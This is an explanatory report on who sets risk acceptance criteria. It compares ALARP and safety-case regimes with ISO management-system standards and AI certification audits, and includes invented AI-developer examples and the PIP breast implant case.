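# Who sets risk acceptance criteria: management-system standards, safety case regimes and the certification of catastrophic AI risk

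## What risk acceptance criteria are and who can set them

A risk acceptance criterion is an upper limit on risk. An organisation must reduce any risk above the limit or stop the activity that creates it. Engineers use such limits for chemical works, railways, ships and nuclear plants, and developers of advanced AI models have begun to publish their own thresholds for catastrophic harm. Who chooses the limit varies by field. The managers of a factory certified to ISO 45001, the international standard for managing health and safety at work, might score every hazard from 1 to 25 and require action on anything above 15 before work continues. An auditor checks how they run the scheme, but the managers choose the threshold. For British nuclear reactors, the regulator publishes numerical limits, including a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of death for a member of the public, and its inspectors use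 them as a guide when judging whether a plant is safe enough.

The difference matters for AI because companies can already obtain certificates like the factory's for how they manage AI systems, under the standard ISO/IEC 42001. If someone certified that an AI developer keeps the risk of catastrophe acceptably low, the certificate's value would depend heavily on who decided what "acceptably low" means.

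### Risk criteria and the numbers they carry

Risk acceptance criteria fall under the general term "risk criteria", which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines as "terms of reference against which the significance of risk is evaluated". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reprints ISO's vocabulary unchanged. According to the notes to the definition, risk criteria depend on the organisation's objectives and circumstances and can come from laws, standards or policies. A firm's limit therefore counts as a risk criterion whether the firm set it or took it from a statute. ISO defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk" but does not specify who makes that decision.

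A risk acceptance criterion is the risk criterion that serves as the upper limit. Many schemes also have a lower limit. *Risk Acceptance and Cost Benefit Criteria Applied in the Maritime Industry* (Spouge, Skjong and Olufsen, 2015) compared practice in several industries and found that criteria typically divide risk into an unacceptable region, a negligible region, and a middle region where people tolerate the risk but should try to reduce it. Risk in the middle region is usually called "tolerable", which is weaker than "acceptable". *Risk Assessment*, lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains that tolerating a risk means keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible, whereas accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it is.

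Individual risk is the chance that one person dies from the activity in a year. The person is usually hypothetical. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of a child who is always at home in the house nearest to a major hazard. For personnel, Haugen and Rausand give one in 1,000 a year as an example of a maximum.

The fatal accident rate (FAR) is the number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure, and Haugen and Rausand's example sets a maximum FAR of 10. At that rate, someone who works 2,000 hours a year has a yearly risk of death of one in 5,000, a fifth of the individual limit in the same example. Both limits can apply because a FAR is normally an average over a workforce, while an individual limit can protect the worker with the most dangerous job.

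Societal risk is the chance that a single accident kills many people. Haugen and Rausand quote an HSE criterion under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if analysts expect it more often than once in 5,000 years. Other authorities draw a whole line, called an FN criterion, which gives the highest permitted frequency (F) of accidents with N or more deaths. The steepness of the line expresses how much worse one large accident is than many small ones. Spouge and colleagues list a Hong Kong line of 0.001/N a year and a Dutch line of 0.001/N² a year. For accidents with at least 10 deaths, the Hong Kong line permits one in 10,000 years and the Dutch line one in 100,000. For accidents with at least 1,000 deaths, the Hong Kong line permits one in a million years and the Dutch line one in a billion.

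There is no technical way to choose between these slopes. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* gives reasons for some extra aversion to large accidents, such as overwhelmed emergency services, but says these reasons cannot justify the particular exponent of two. Several of the lines that Spouge and colleagues list also end at 1,000 deaths, so they give no criterion for larger accidents.

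Criteria need not contain a number. Haugen and Rausand cite a French rule that new guided transport systems must be at least as safe overall as any equivalent existing system, and an engineering rule that no single failure should lead to an accident. The imaginary factory uses a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, in which someone has coloured some squares red to mark unacceptable risk. Whatever its form, the limit is a value judgement. *Risk criteria* (2017), by the Norwegian risk-management company DNV, says the numbers represent "the organisation's own judgement", which technical advice can guide but cannot determine.

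### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires the dutyholder, the organisation that bears the safety duty, to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), even if the risk is already below a set limit. Statutes more often say "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same test. The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 court judgment. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff, describes the test as weighing risk against money, time and trouble, with a bias towards safety. The dutyholder must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the money, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

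An invented example shows what the tilt does. An explosion in a chemical store would kill ten workers, and engineers estimate its chance at one in 10,000 a year. The store has 20 years of use left. Moving the chemicals to an unstaffed building would remove the danger entirely, and the number of deaths the company could expect to avert is

10 × 1/10,000 × 20 = 0.02.

Suppose the company values the prevention of one death at £2 million. The benefit of the move is then £40,000. If the move costs £100,000, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP the company would probably still have to go ahead, because a cost 2.5 times the benefit is not obviously grossly disproportionate. If the move cost £4 million, a hundred times the benefit, the company could decline.

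HSE has no formula for where between those two prices disproportion becomes gross, but it does record some rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures HSE gave the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. On the figure for workers, the £100,000 move passes.

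Cost-benefit analysis can justify little spending to prevent a rare catastrophe, and the amount depends heavily on the estimated probability. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a chance of one in 100,000 a year at a plant with 25 years left to run. Eliminating the risk is worth £9,283 at 2003 prices, so even with a disproportion factor of 10 the company need spend only about £93,000. If the true chance were ten times higher, the justified spending would also be ten times higher. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and it does not let such a calculation settle the matter alone. A favourable result cannot justify an intolerable risk or a departure from recognised good practice.

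Most ALARP decisions involve no calculation. Inspectors compare the plant with established good practice. They and the dutyholder work from first principles only where no such practice exists, as with some new technologies.

The result also depends on whose costs and benefits are counted. Haugen and Rausand note that, from a company's point of view, often few or no safety measures pay for themselves once insurance and tax are taken into account. HSE's method counts deaths among the public as well as among staff, and disregards whether the company can afford the measure. ALARP therefore works as a criterion that no one writes down in advance. The dutyholder argues that it has done enough, HSE forms a view, and a court decides if they disagree.

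### Management systems, certificates and safety cases

A management-system standard, such as ISO 9001 on quality, sets requirements for how an organisation plans, runs and improves its processes. The rules for committees that draft these standards require the standards to suit organisations of every size, sector and culture (ISO/IEC, 2021). The rules also forbid the standards from including "performance levels (i.e. setting of limits)" for the products or services of the organisation that applies them. Under the 2021 edition, a management-system standard could not set a maximum failure rate for a car brake, or for an AI model sold as a product. The ban's wording does not cover risks to the organisation's own workers.

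Certification is written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specified requirements. ISO explains that it writes standards and leaves certification to separate bodies. A management-system standard sets requirements for the system, so the certificate also concerns the system. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* says customers can expect a certified organisation to supply products that consistently meet requirements, but that the certificate does not cover the product itself. (IAF, the International Accreditation Forum, was until this year the world association of accreditation bodies.) Their companion statement on food safety, *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, adds that a certificate does not mean the certifier has verified full compliance with the law.

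One level above certification is accreditation, in which an accreditation body formally recognises that a certification body is competent to certify. It is optional, and ISO points out that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. Since January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has taken over IAF's role as the international authority, as BIPM's *Global ACI* records. Accreditation adds confidence in the auditor. *The Expected outcomes of Management Systems Certification* (2018), published by the Italian accreditation body Accredia, illustrates what the auditor is there to confirm. Its list includes a suitable policy, internal audits, and action on the organisation's own risks, those "associated with its context and objectives". The list does not include a level of risk that the organisation must stay below.

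A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator of an oil platform, for example, identifies what could cause a fire or a blowout, shows what prevents each event and limits the damage, and argues that the remaining risk meets the applicable criterion. Unlike a management-system certificate, a safety case must include a conclusion about the risk of a specific installation. The operator still writes it, though, and someone has to set the criterion for "safe enough".

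### Five questions about who sets the limit

Legislation can supply that criterion, and the clearest case is Dutch law on external safety, which protects people outside the fence of a hazardous site. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, the rules in 2009 limited the risk of death at a given location to one in a million a year for the general population and one in 100,000 for small, less vulnerable groups. The general limit is a hundred times stricter than the British limit for the public, though Spouge and colleagues attribute such differences partly to ALARP, which obliges British operators to keep reducing risk beneath the limit. From January 2008 the Dutch state also required companies to calculate risk with one software package, SAFETI-NL, and standard failure rates, so that results would be comparable between sites. As a result, a company with extra safety equipment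 got the same risk figure as a neighbour without it.

Courts can also set limits, though they rarely state them as numbers. HSE acknowledges that its guidance on ALARP is only its own reading of the law, and that the courts decide whether a dutyholder has complied.

The question of who sets a criterion therefore has several parts. The sections below cover the same five questions for each regime, from ISO's standards to the new laws on AI.

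The first question is who writes the criterion. The answer can be misleading by itself, because a company may write a limit voluntarily or, as in the Norwegian petroleum industry, because the law requires it. It also matters who can reject what the company has written. HSE may refuse a safety case if the design does not reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and it can prevent further work. But where a business could not exist in any other form, HSE accepts that it could only press for the design's risks to be reduced, not reject the design outright.

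Someone must then check that the criterion is met, and whoever does so has a good deal of influence over what it means. A limit of one in a million is lenient or severe depending on the failure rates used in the calculation. The Netherlands dealt with this by requiring particular software for the calculation. In Britain, HSE does the calculation itself for decisions about building near hazardous sites, using information from the site and the local authorities.

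The fourth question is who can change the criterion. A company may loosen a limit it set for itself, and HSE tells its staff that this is acceptable as long as the new level is still ALARP. Inspectors should not enforce the stricter level merely because a few firms once adopted it. Regulators can also tighten or loosen a criterion. HSE expects to ask for more when evidence shows that a hazard is worse than people thought, and to accept less when the hazard proves milder.

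Finally, criteria differ in what follows from a breach. Spouge and colleagues recommend that shipping authorities treat a breach of a societal risk line as a sign that there may be room for improvement, not as proof that the risk is unacceptable. A company that exceeds its own criterion may only have to produce a corrective action plan, whereas a regulator can respond to a breach by stopping the work or prosecuting. Exceeding the same figure, such as one in 10,000 a year, can therefore prompt a discussion in one regime and be grounds for closing a plant in another.

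## ISO 9001, ISO 45001 and ISO/IEC 42001: the organisation writes its own criteria

ISO writes its management-system standards to a common template. ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), describes this template as identical clause numbers, titles, text and core definitions. ISO 9001 and ISO 45001 share it, so all three standards deal with risk in clause 6.1, but the wording of the clause differs. ISO 9001 requires the least, ISO 45001 adds criteria for assessing risks to workers, and only ISO/IEC 42001 expressly requires the organisation to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

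According to ISO's *Occupational health and safety management systems* (2018), "shall" indicates a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An auditor can fault a company for failing to meet a requirement, but most of the detailed advice on how to judge risk uses "should".

### ISO 9001: risks without criteria

Under the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, an organisation must determine which risks and opportunities it needs to address and plan actions in proportion to their possible effect on its products and services. It does not have to set risk criteria and, according to an annex to the standard, needs no formal risk-management method or documented risk process. A bakery could satisfy the requirement by discussing once a year what might go wrong, such as an oven failing, and deciding what to do about it.

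The limits under ISO 9001 apply to products. A company must establish the requirements for what it sells, including legal ones, and check the product against acceptance criteria before releasing it. If a carmaker orders brake discs accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the supplier must meet that tolerance, but the carmaker rather than ISO 9001 sets it.

A new edition is replacing this text. ISO announced 16 September 2026 as its publication date, according to NSF's *ISO 9001:2026 published on September 16 2026*. DNV's *The draft ISO 9001:2026 has been released* reports that the draft split clause 6.1 into three subclauses and separated risks from opportunities. Omnex's *What's Changing in ISO 9001:2026* (2026), a consultancy's summary, adds that organisations must now "analyze and evaluate" risks.

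The word "evaluate" could matter because, in ISO/IEC 42001, evaluating a risk means comparing it with risk criteria. If auditors read the new ISO 9001 in the same way, certified companies will need some kind of criteria, although they will still choose their own. This inference may rely too heavily on one verb in a consultancy's summary. In *ISO 9001:2026*, ANSI, the American member body of ISO, describes the revision as mainly editorial improvements and clarifications that keep the 2015 edition's fundamental requirements.

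### ISO 45001: criteria, and pressure to reduce risk

Clause 6.1.2.2 of ISO 45001 requires an organisation to define its method and criteria for assessing health and safety risks, apply them systematically and keep a record of them. According to its scope clause, the standard "does not state specific criteria" for safety performance, so the organisation decides what level of risk is acceptable. The imaginary factory that acts on hazards scoring above 15 would also conform if its threshold were 10 or 20.

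Other clauses call for the factory to reduce risk whatever threshold it has chosen. Its safety policy must include a commitment to eliminate hazards and reduce risks. Clause 8.1.2 sets an order of preference for safety measures, called the hierarchy of controls. If the factory scores the noise from a metal press at 12, below its threshold, its managers should still ask whether they can buy the parts ready-pressed and remove the press. If they cannot, they consider a quieter machine, then an enclosure around the existing one, then shorter shifts beside it, and finally ear defenders.

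The hierarchy ranks kinds of measure but gives no rule about cost, so it does not determine how quiet the factory must become. An annex mentions reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable, but the annex is informative and adds no requirements, so ISO 45001 does not impose the British test of gross disproportion.

Unlike the other two standards, ISO 45001 also gives workers a part in these decisions. Managers must consult non-managerial workers on the safety policy and objectives, which means seeking their views before deciding. When identifying hazards, assessing risks and choosing control measures, managers must emphasise workers' participation, which ISO defines as "involvement in decision-making". Neither right lets workers veto a decision, so managers can keep a threshold of 15 after workers have argued for 10.

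A union can gain more influence over the criteria through a collective agreement. ISO 45001 requires the organisation to identify the legal and other requirements that apply to it, and it counts the provisions of collective agreements among them. If the factory signs an agreement that caps noise at a given level, its management system has to meet that cap. Auditors can then check compliance with the cap, but the factory and the union have to agree on it first because ISO 45001 doesn't specify one.

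ISO acknowledges in the introduction to ISO 45001 that adopting the standard "will not in itself guarantee prevention of work-related injury". In *ISO revisions 2026*, the German certifier TÜV NORD expects a new edition of the standard in 2027.

### ISO/IEC 42001: from criteria to accepted risk

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reprints ISO/IEC 42001 without changes. Clause 6.1.1 requires the organisation to "establish and maintain AI risk criteria". These criteria must help it distinguish acceptable from non-acceptable risks, assess and treat risks, and judge their impacts. The clause gives no figure, scale or list of intolerable harms.

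NIST, the US standards agency, reads clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 as a matter of the organisation's own risk tolerance. In a table that matches its AI risk framework to the final draft of the standard, it pairs the clause with the framework's item on determining and documenting "organizational risk tolerances".

The organisation also has some say over what counts as a risk. ISO/IEC 42001 uses ISO's general definition, "effect of uncertainty", but a note to clause 6.1.1 leaves it to each organisation to adopt a view of risk suited to its context. A hospital might define risk as injury to patients, and a bank might include financial loss.

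Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to design a risk assessment process that identifies risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives. The organisation analyses each risk, compares the result with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first. The process must be able to give "consistent, valid and comparable results", so a company should not change its rating of the same hazard without a reason. The analysis must also cover consequences for individuals and societies, so a developer cannot count only its own fines and lost sales.

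The requirement on likelihood is weaker, because the organisation need only assess it "where applicable". A developer that has no credible way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe may be able to argue that the condition does not apply. Its criterion for catastrophic harm could then be written without any numbers.

**Risk treatment and the statement of applicability (clause 6.1.3).** Treatment means deciding what to do about a risk and which controls to use. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a content filter or a rule that two people must approve a release. The organisation compares its controls with the 38 in Annex A to check that it has not missed a necessary one. It does not have to use them all. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and explains why it included some and excluded others.

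An organisation may exclude a control if its risk assessment did not find the control necessary. Since the assessment uses the organisation's own criteria, looser criteria can justify a shorter list of controls. The organisation must still write down its reasoning, and an auditor can check whether that reasoning is coherent.

Many of the controls in Annex A require a process or a document but leave its content to the organisation. One control requires the organisation to ensure that "appropriate requirements are met" before deploying a system, and the organisation decides which requirements are appropriate. The accompanying guidance suggests release criteria and acceptable error rates. If a system misses the organisation's evaluation criteria, the guidance recommends reconsidering or managing the deficiencies, but does not recommend withholding the system.

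Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 also requires the organisation to assess what an AI system could do to individuals, groups and societies, including through "foreseeable misuse". The guidance covers harms ranging from unfair loan decisions to election misinformation and deaths caused by malfunctions. The organisation must consider the findings in its risk assessment, but a grave finding does not automatically block deployment. The organisation decides which outsiders, if any, may see the results.

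The organisation can also choose its own method. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, tells customers they can pick whichever impact-assessment tools suit their use.

Under clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, "designated management" must approve the risk treatment plan and the acceptance of residual risks, meaning those that remain after treatment. The organisation chooses these managers. No clause expressly requires the residual risk to fall below the organisation's own criterion before they approve it. A company therefore appears able to accept a risk that exceeds its criterion, with a manager's approval, instead of reducing the risk or stopping the activity.

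An organisation can accept a risk mainly because it has little power to reduce it. Schellman's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) describes how StackAware, a small AI risk consultancy, prepared for certification. StackAware used OpenAI's products and knew from a 2023 breach that one customer's data could leak to another. It wanted a separate installation but judged that it lacked the leverage to get one. Because the products were useful, it accepted the risk of another leak. It passed some of its copyright risk to OpenAI through an indemnity, and reduced other risks by opting out of model training on its data.

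Schellman certified StackAware, which had done more than the minimum by applying every control in Annex A. The account comes from StackAware's founder and a Schellman employee, who both had reasons to present the exercise favourably. The reasoning is still sensible for a small customer of a large supplier, but it would be harder to defend for a large developer, which could change the product.

### What the guidance standards add

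ISO 31000, ISO's general guideline on risk management, gives more advice about choosing criteria. It recommends that an organisation specify the amount and type of risk it may take in relation to its objectives. The criteria should reflect the organisation's values and resources and take account of its obligations and stakeholders' views. ISO wrote the guideline as guidance and does not intend it for certification, so a company can ignore the advice about stakeholders without losing a certificate.

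ISO/IEC 23894 applies the approach to AI, and ISO/IEC (2023) describes it as guidance that an organisation can customise to its own context. ISO/IEC 42001 refers to it in a note on how much risk an organisation is willing to take, but such notes do not create requirements. Neither document gives the number that clause 6.1.1 leaves out.

Adams's *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001* reports that early adopters want to treat AI risks like any other risks but find them more subjective. Two careful teams could therefore disagree about how large a risk is before they discuss how much risk to accept. The draft European standard summarised in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* requires providers to set objective acceptability criteria, but it also specifies no acceptable levels.

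### Two developers with one model

An invented example shows the effect of the criterion alone. Two companies, Alder and Birch, develop chat assistants from the same openly available model. Both worry that a criminal will use their assistant for a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Their analysts agree that, without extra safeguards, each assistant has a 2% chance a year of being used in at least one such attack. Real estimates would be much less certain, and the two teams would probably disagree.

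Alder's criterion accepts a chance of up to 3% a year. Birch's accepts 0.5%. Each company follows the clauses in order.

Alder compares 2% with 3% and records the risk as acceptable. Its managers consider the impact assessment, which describes what a shutdown would do to patients, and keep the rating. In its statement of applicability, Alder explains why it needs no special control against cyberattacks. The designated manager signs, and Alder releases the assistant.

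Birch compares the same 2% with its own limit of 0.5%, so it has to treat the risk. It adds a filter that blocks requests for attack code and checks the identity of its heaviest users. Its analysts estimate that these measures reduce the chance to 0.4%. The designated manager accepts the remaining risk, and Birch releases its assistant too.

Both companies can conform to ISO/IEC 42001, even though hospitals face five times as much risk from Alder's assistant as from Birch's. Each has criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risk, a repeatable assessment, reasons for its choice of controls and a manager's approval. An auditor could criticise Alder for a careless estimate or a missing record, but would struggle to find a clause under which 3% is too high.

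Suppose that Alder improves the model and its analysts raise their estimate to 4%. Alder could add safeguards, cancel the release, have its designated manager accept the excess, or raise the criterion to 5%. The standard requires the company to make changes to its management system in a planned way, and top management must periodically review whether the system is still suitable. An auditor might well ask why the criterion rose just as the risk did, but no clause prohibits the change, provided that no law or contract fixes the criterion.

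Birch meanwhile pays for a filter and identity checks that Alder does without, but both hold certificates of conformity with the same standard. A customer who sees only the certificates cannot tell which company is stricter. To find out, the customer would have to see each company's criteria, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not require either to publish.

### What limits the organisation's choice

The law is the firmest limit on the criteria an organisation can set. An AI policy under ISO/IEC 42001 must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and the notes on the organisation's context mention legal requirements and regulators' decisions. If a statute capped the risk of such an attack at 1% a year, Alder could not rely on its 3% criterion. The statute would bind Alder whether or not it followed an ISO standard. The British Standards Institution states in *BS EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024*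 (2024) that complying with a British Standard "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

ISO/IEC 42001 adds no prohibitions of its own, either in its requirements or in its list of controls. Callaghan Innovation's *Managing AI risks*, a fact sheet for businesses from New Zealand's innovation agency, wrongly states that the standard prohibits certain inherently high-risk systems. The mistake might come from a note in the standard about the laws an organisation may face, which mentions prohibited uses of AI.

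Customers can impose limits through contracts. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation must identify its interested parties and their requirements, then determine which of those requirements its management system will address. Advisera's *11 key changes to implement for ISO 9001:2026* warns that the similar choice in ISO 9001 does not allow a company to disregard the law or commitments it has accepted from customers. A hospital chain that buys Alder's assistant could therefore make a limit of 0.5% a condition of the sale. Hospitals that buy nothing from Alder cannot do this, even though a criminal could use the assistant against them. This is a serious weakness in managing catastrophic risk, because most of the people at risk would not be customers.

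The policy commitments required by ISO/IEC 42001 offer less protection than those required by ISO 45001. Under ISO 45001, the safety policy must commit the organisation to reducing risks to workers. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI policy must commit it to meeting applicable requirements and improving its management system, but the clause does not mention reducing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001 also does not require the organisation to consult its staff about the criteria. Annex A includes a control that lets staff report concerns, and the guidance recommends confidentiality and protection from reprisals. An engineer at Alder could use that channel to object to the 3% limit, but Alder's managers would still decide whether to change it.

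The organisation must also follow its own rules. Under ISO 45001, a nonconformity includes failing to meet requirements the organisation has set for itself, and internal audits under ISO/IEC 42001 must check conformity with such requirements. If Alder ignored its own limit and released the assistant without the manager's approval, it would have to correct the failure, look for the cause and consider how to prevent a repeat. Corrective action must be "appropriate to the effects" of the failure, and Alder's managers would be the first to judge what is appropriate. An outside certifier can refuse or withdraw a certificate but cannot take the assistant off the market.

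The organisation also largely decides what evidence it collects. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to monitor the performance of its AI management system but lets it decide what to measure, according to *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Alder might count blocked requests and never investigate the attacks that succeed.

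### Developers' certificates and their scope

The organisation also sets the scope of its management system, and a certificate covers nothing outside it. Clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to consider its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties when setting the scope, and to document the result. If a company includes only one division, "the organization" in every clause means that division, and "top management" means the people who run it.

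Several companies that build advanced AI models have obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Amazon Web Services announced an accredited certificate in November 2024, covering Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Customers use Bedrock to reach models from several developers, including Amazon, but the certificate is not a judgement on how dangerous any of those models might be. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced accredited certification of its AI management system in January 2025.

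The services named in the scope matter because a developer's most serious risks may arise elsewhere. A company could include its public chat service and leave out a model that only its own researchers use. If someone stole that model, or the researchers lost control of it, the event would fall outside the certified system. Anyone who relies on a certificate as evidence about catastrophic risk needs to know whether its scope includes training and internal use as well as the products on sale.

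### Why the standards leave the level open

ISO and IEC designed ISO/IEC 42001 for any organisation that provides or uses products containing AI, "regardless of size, type and nature". The sectors they list include health, defence, finance and energy. ISO 45001 is similarly broad, and its definition of an organisation includes a sole trader. A single maximum level of risk would probably not suit products as different as a spam filter, a medical scanner and a self-driving lorry.

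ISO/IEC 42001 avoids specific guidance on management processes and lets each organisation combine other standards with its own experience. Its introduction explains that an organisation's objectives, size and structure affect how it sets up its system, and that governance has to be balanced against innovation. The standard is also meant to be used alongside standards for particular sectors. An annex suggests using it with ISO 22000 where AI helps to produce food, and with ISO 13485 where AI forms part of a medical device.

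These are good reasons for leaving out a universal number, but not for giving the organisation's own managers the final say on the number it picks. A standard for every sector could still require companies to publish their criteria or have an independent person approve them. The cost to a small firm would be a better objection to such rules than the variety of uses. The argument from variety is also weaker for the most capable general-purpose models, because few companies build them and a catastrophe would harm the public in much the same way whichever company's model was involved.

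## What certification auditors check, and what they missed in the PIP breast implant case

A company that writes its own criteria still has to satisfy an outside auditor before it gets a certificate. Auditors of every management-system standard work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international rules for certification bodies. In July 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, added rules for AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). India's accreditation board, NABCB, assesses certifiers with a checklist that reproduces the requirements of both standards, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*. AWS and Anthropic announced their certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so their first audits could not have followed the published text.

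### From application to certificate

Suppose that Alder, the imaginary developer that accepts a 3% yearly chance of a hospital attack, applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certifier checks its own competence for the job, signs a contract and looks at the scope Alder proposes. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that Alder's risk assessment covers facilities the system shares with other organisations, such as computers and networks. These rules make it harder to leave out awkward activities, but they start from the AI system the company puts forward, so a developer could probably still omit a research model that runs separately.

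Before the audit, the certifier asks whether Alder will withhold anything as confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it cannot audit the system adequately without that material, the audit cannot take place until Alder grants access.

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and judge whether Alder is ready for stage 2. They warn Alder about anything that could count as a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) in that stage, so that Alder can fix it first.

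In stage 2, the auditors check whether Alder does what its documents describe. Under ISO/IEC 42006, one objective of this stage is to confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". The auditors interview staff, watch them work and read records. They might pick one recent release and ask for the risk estimate, the comparison with the 3% limit and the manager's signature.

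Auditors see only a sample of the company's work. They must tell the client this at the closing meeting, and their report carries a disclaimer saying the same. The resulting uncertainty can be large. If Alder made 200 release decisions in a year and ignored its own limit in 10 of them, an auditor who picked 10 decisions at random would have a 59% chance of picking none of the bad ones. The chance would be higher still if Alder could steer the auditor towards its best files.

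Auditors grade nonconformities as major or minor. Broadly, a major one casts doubt on whether the management system can do its job. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformities, but for minor ones it need only accept the company's plan to correct them. If the certifier cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. The people who decide whether to grant the certificate must not have carried out the audit.

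The certificate normally runs for three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers less than the original audit but always includes complaints, internal audits and any changes. They carry out a fuller recertification audit in the third year. The certifier agrees the dates with the client in advance. It may visit unannounced to investigate a complaint or follow up a suspension, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not require routine surprise visits.

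If a company fails the requirements seriously or persistently, the certifier suspends its certificate, usually for no more than six months, and withdraws it if the problem remains. The certifier must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what it covers. It must keep almost everything else confidential unless the client consents to disclosure or the law requires it, so an auditor who found Alder's 3% limit alarming could not normally warn the hospitals.

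### Whether an auditor can object to a lax criterion

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to record each nonconformity against a specific requirement, with the evidence for it. The requirements come from the standard and from the processes and documents that the client has developed for its own management system. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum level of risk, so the only maximum an auditor can apply to Alder is the one Alder has set. She can raise a nonconformity if Alder has not set a criterion, has not kept a record of it, or has released an assistant without applying it, but not just because she thinks 3% is too high.

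Neither set of rules directly addresses how strict a self-set criterion must be, so this conclusion depends on how the clauses fit together. An auditor still has some indirect ways to object. Alder's criteria must help it distinguish acceptable from non-acceptable risks, and a limit of 100% would fail that test because it would accept everything. Auditors must also tell the client about inconsistencies between its policy, objectives and targets. If Alder's AI policy promised that its products would never endanger patients, the 3% limit would contradict it. Alder could remove the contradiction by either tightening the limit or softening the policy.

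An auditor has more power over a company's risk estimate than over its risk limit. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to ensure that the client's risk assessment adequately reflects its activities, and that the client has used the assessment to identify the necessary controls. Alder's analysts put the chance of an attack at 2% a year. If they had ignored criminals who trick the assistant into dropping its safeguards, the auditor could challenge the assessment as incomplete. If the corrected estimate were 5%, it would exceed Alder's own limit, and Alder would have to respond.

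The auditor could also record the 3% limit as an "opportunity for improvement", which is weaker than a nonconformity and does not prevent certification. She could not propose 0.5% instead, because auditors may not recommend specific solutions. She also could not rely on the law in general. The audit must determine whether the management system can keep the company within its legal obligations, but according to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

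If Alder later raised its limit to 5%, the next surveillance audit would have to review the change. The auditor could check whether Alder had followed its own procedure, but could judge the limit itself only if the audit criteria included a document that sets a limit. ISO/IEC 42006 appears to allow this, since it lets certification require documents besides ISO/IEC 42001.

### Who may audit, and who pays

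Under ISO/IEC 42006, an auditor of AI management systems needs at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, 24 hours of relevant training and some previous auditing experience. The team must know all the controls in Annex A and understand AI risk assessment, and it may bring in technical experts. Such a team should be able to tell whether Alder followed its stated method. Judging whether 2% is a sound estimate is harder and requires expertise in cyberattacks, which the general rules on experience do not guarantee.

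There are still few experienced AI auditors. An audit team leader should normally have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. During a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication, three audits of information-security systems are enough.

Under the impartiality rules, a certifier may not provide its ISO/IEC 42001 clients with consultancy on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits. It also cannot outsource AI audits, and it needs insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover.

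Under these rules, the company still chooses its certifier and pays the fee. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers to let financial pressure compromise their impartiality and requires them to assess threats to it. The certifier's top management then decides whether the remaining threat is "within the level of acceptable risk". The standard doesn't specify that level, so the certifier sets its own risk acceptance criterion, but it must consult a balanced range of interested parties, and an accreditation body may examine how it handles these threats.

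### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made silicone breast implants. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) describes how it was inspected. European law allowed medical devices on the market only if they met safety requirements. For the riskiest class, a manufacturer could show this through an audit of its quality system by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products under EU law. The manufacturer chose its own notified body, and PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company.

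This arrangement was more demanding than an ordinary ISO certificate. Legislation set the product requirements, and for the riskiest class of device the notified body had to examine the design as well as the management system. Breast implants joined that class in September 2003.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

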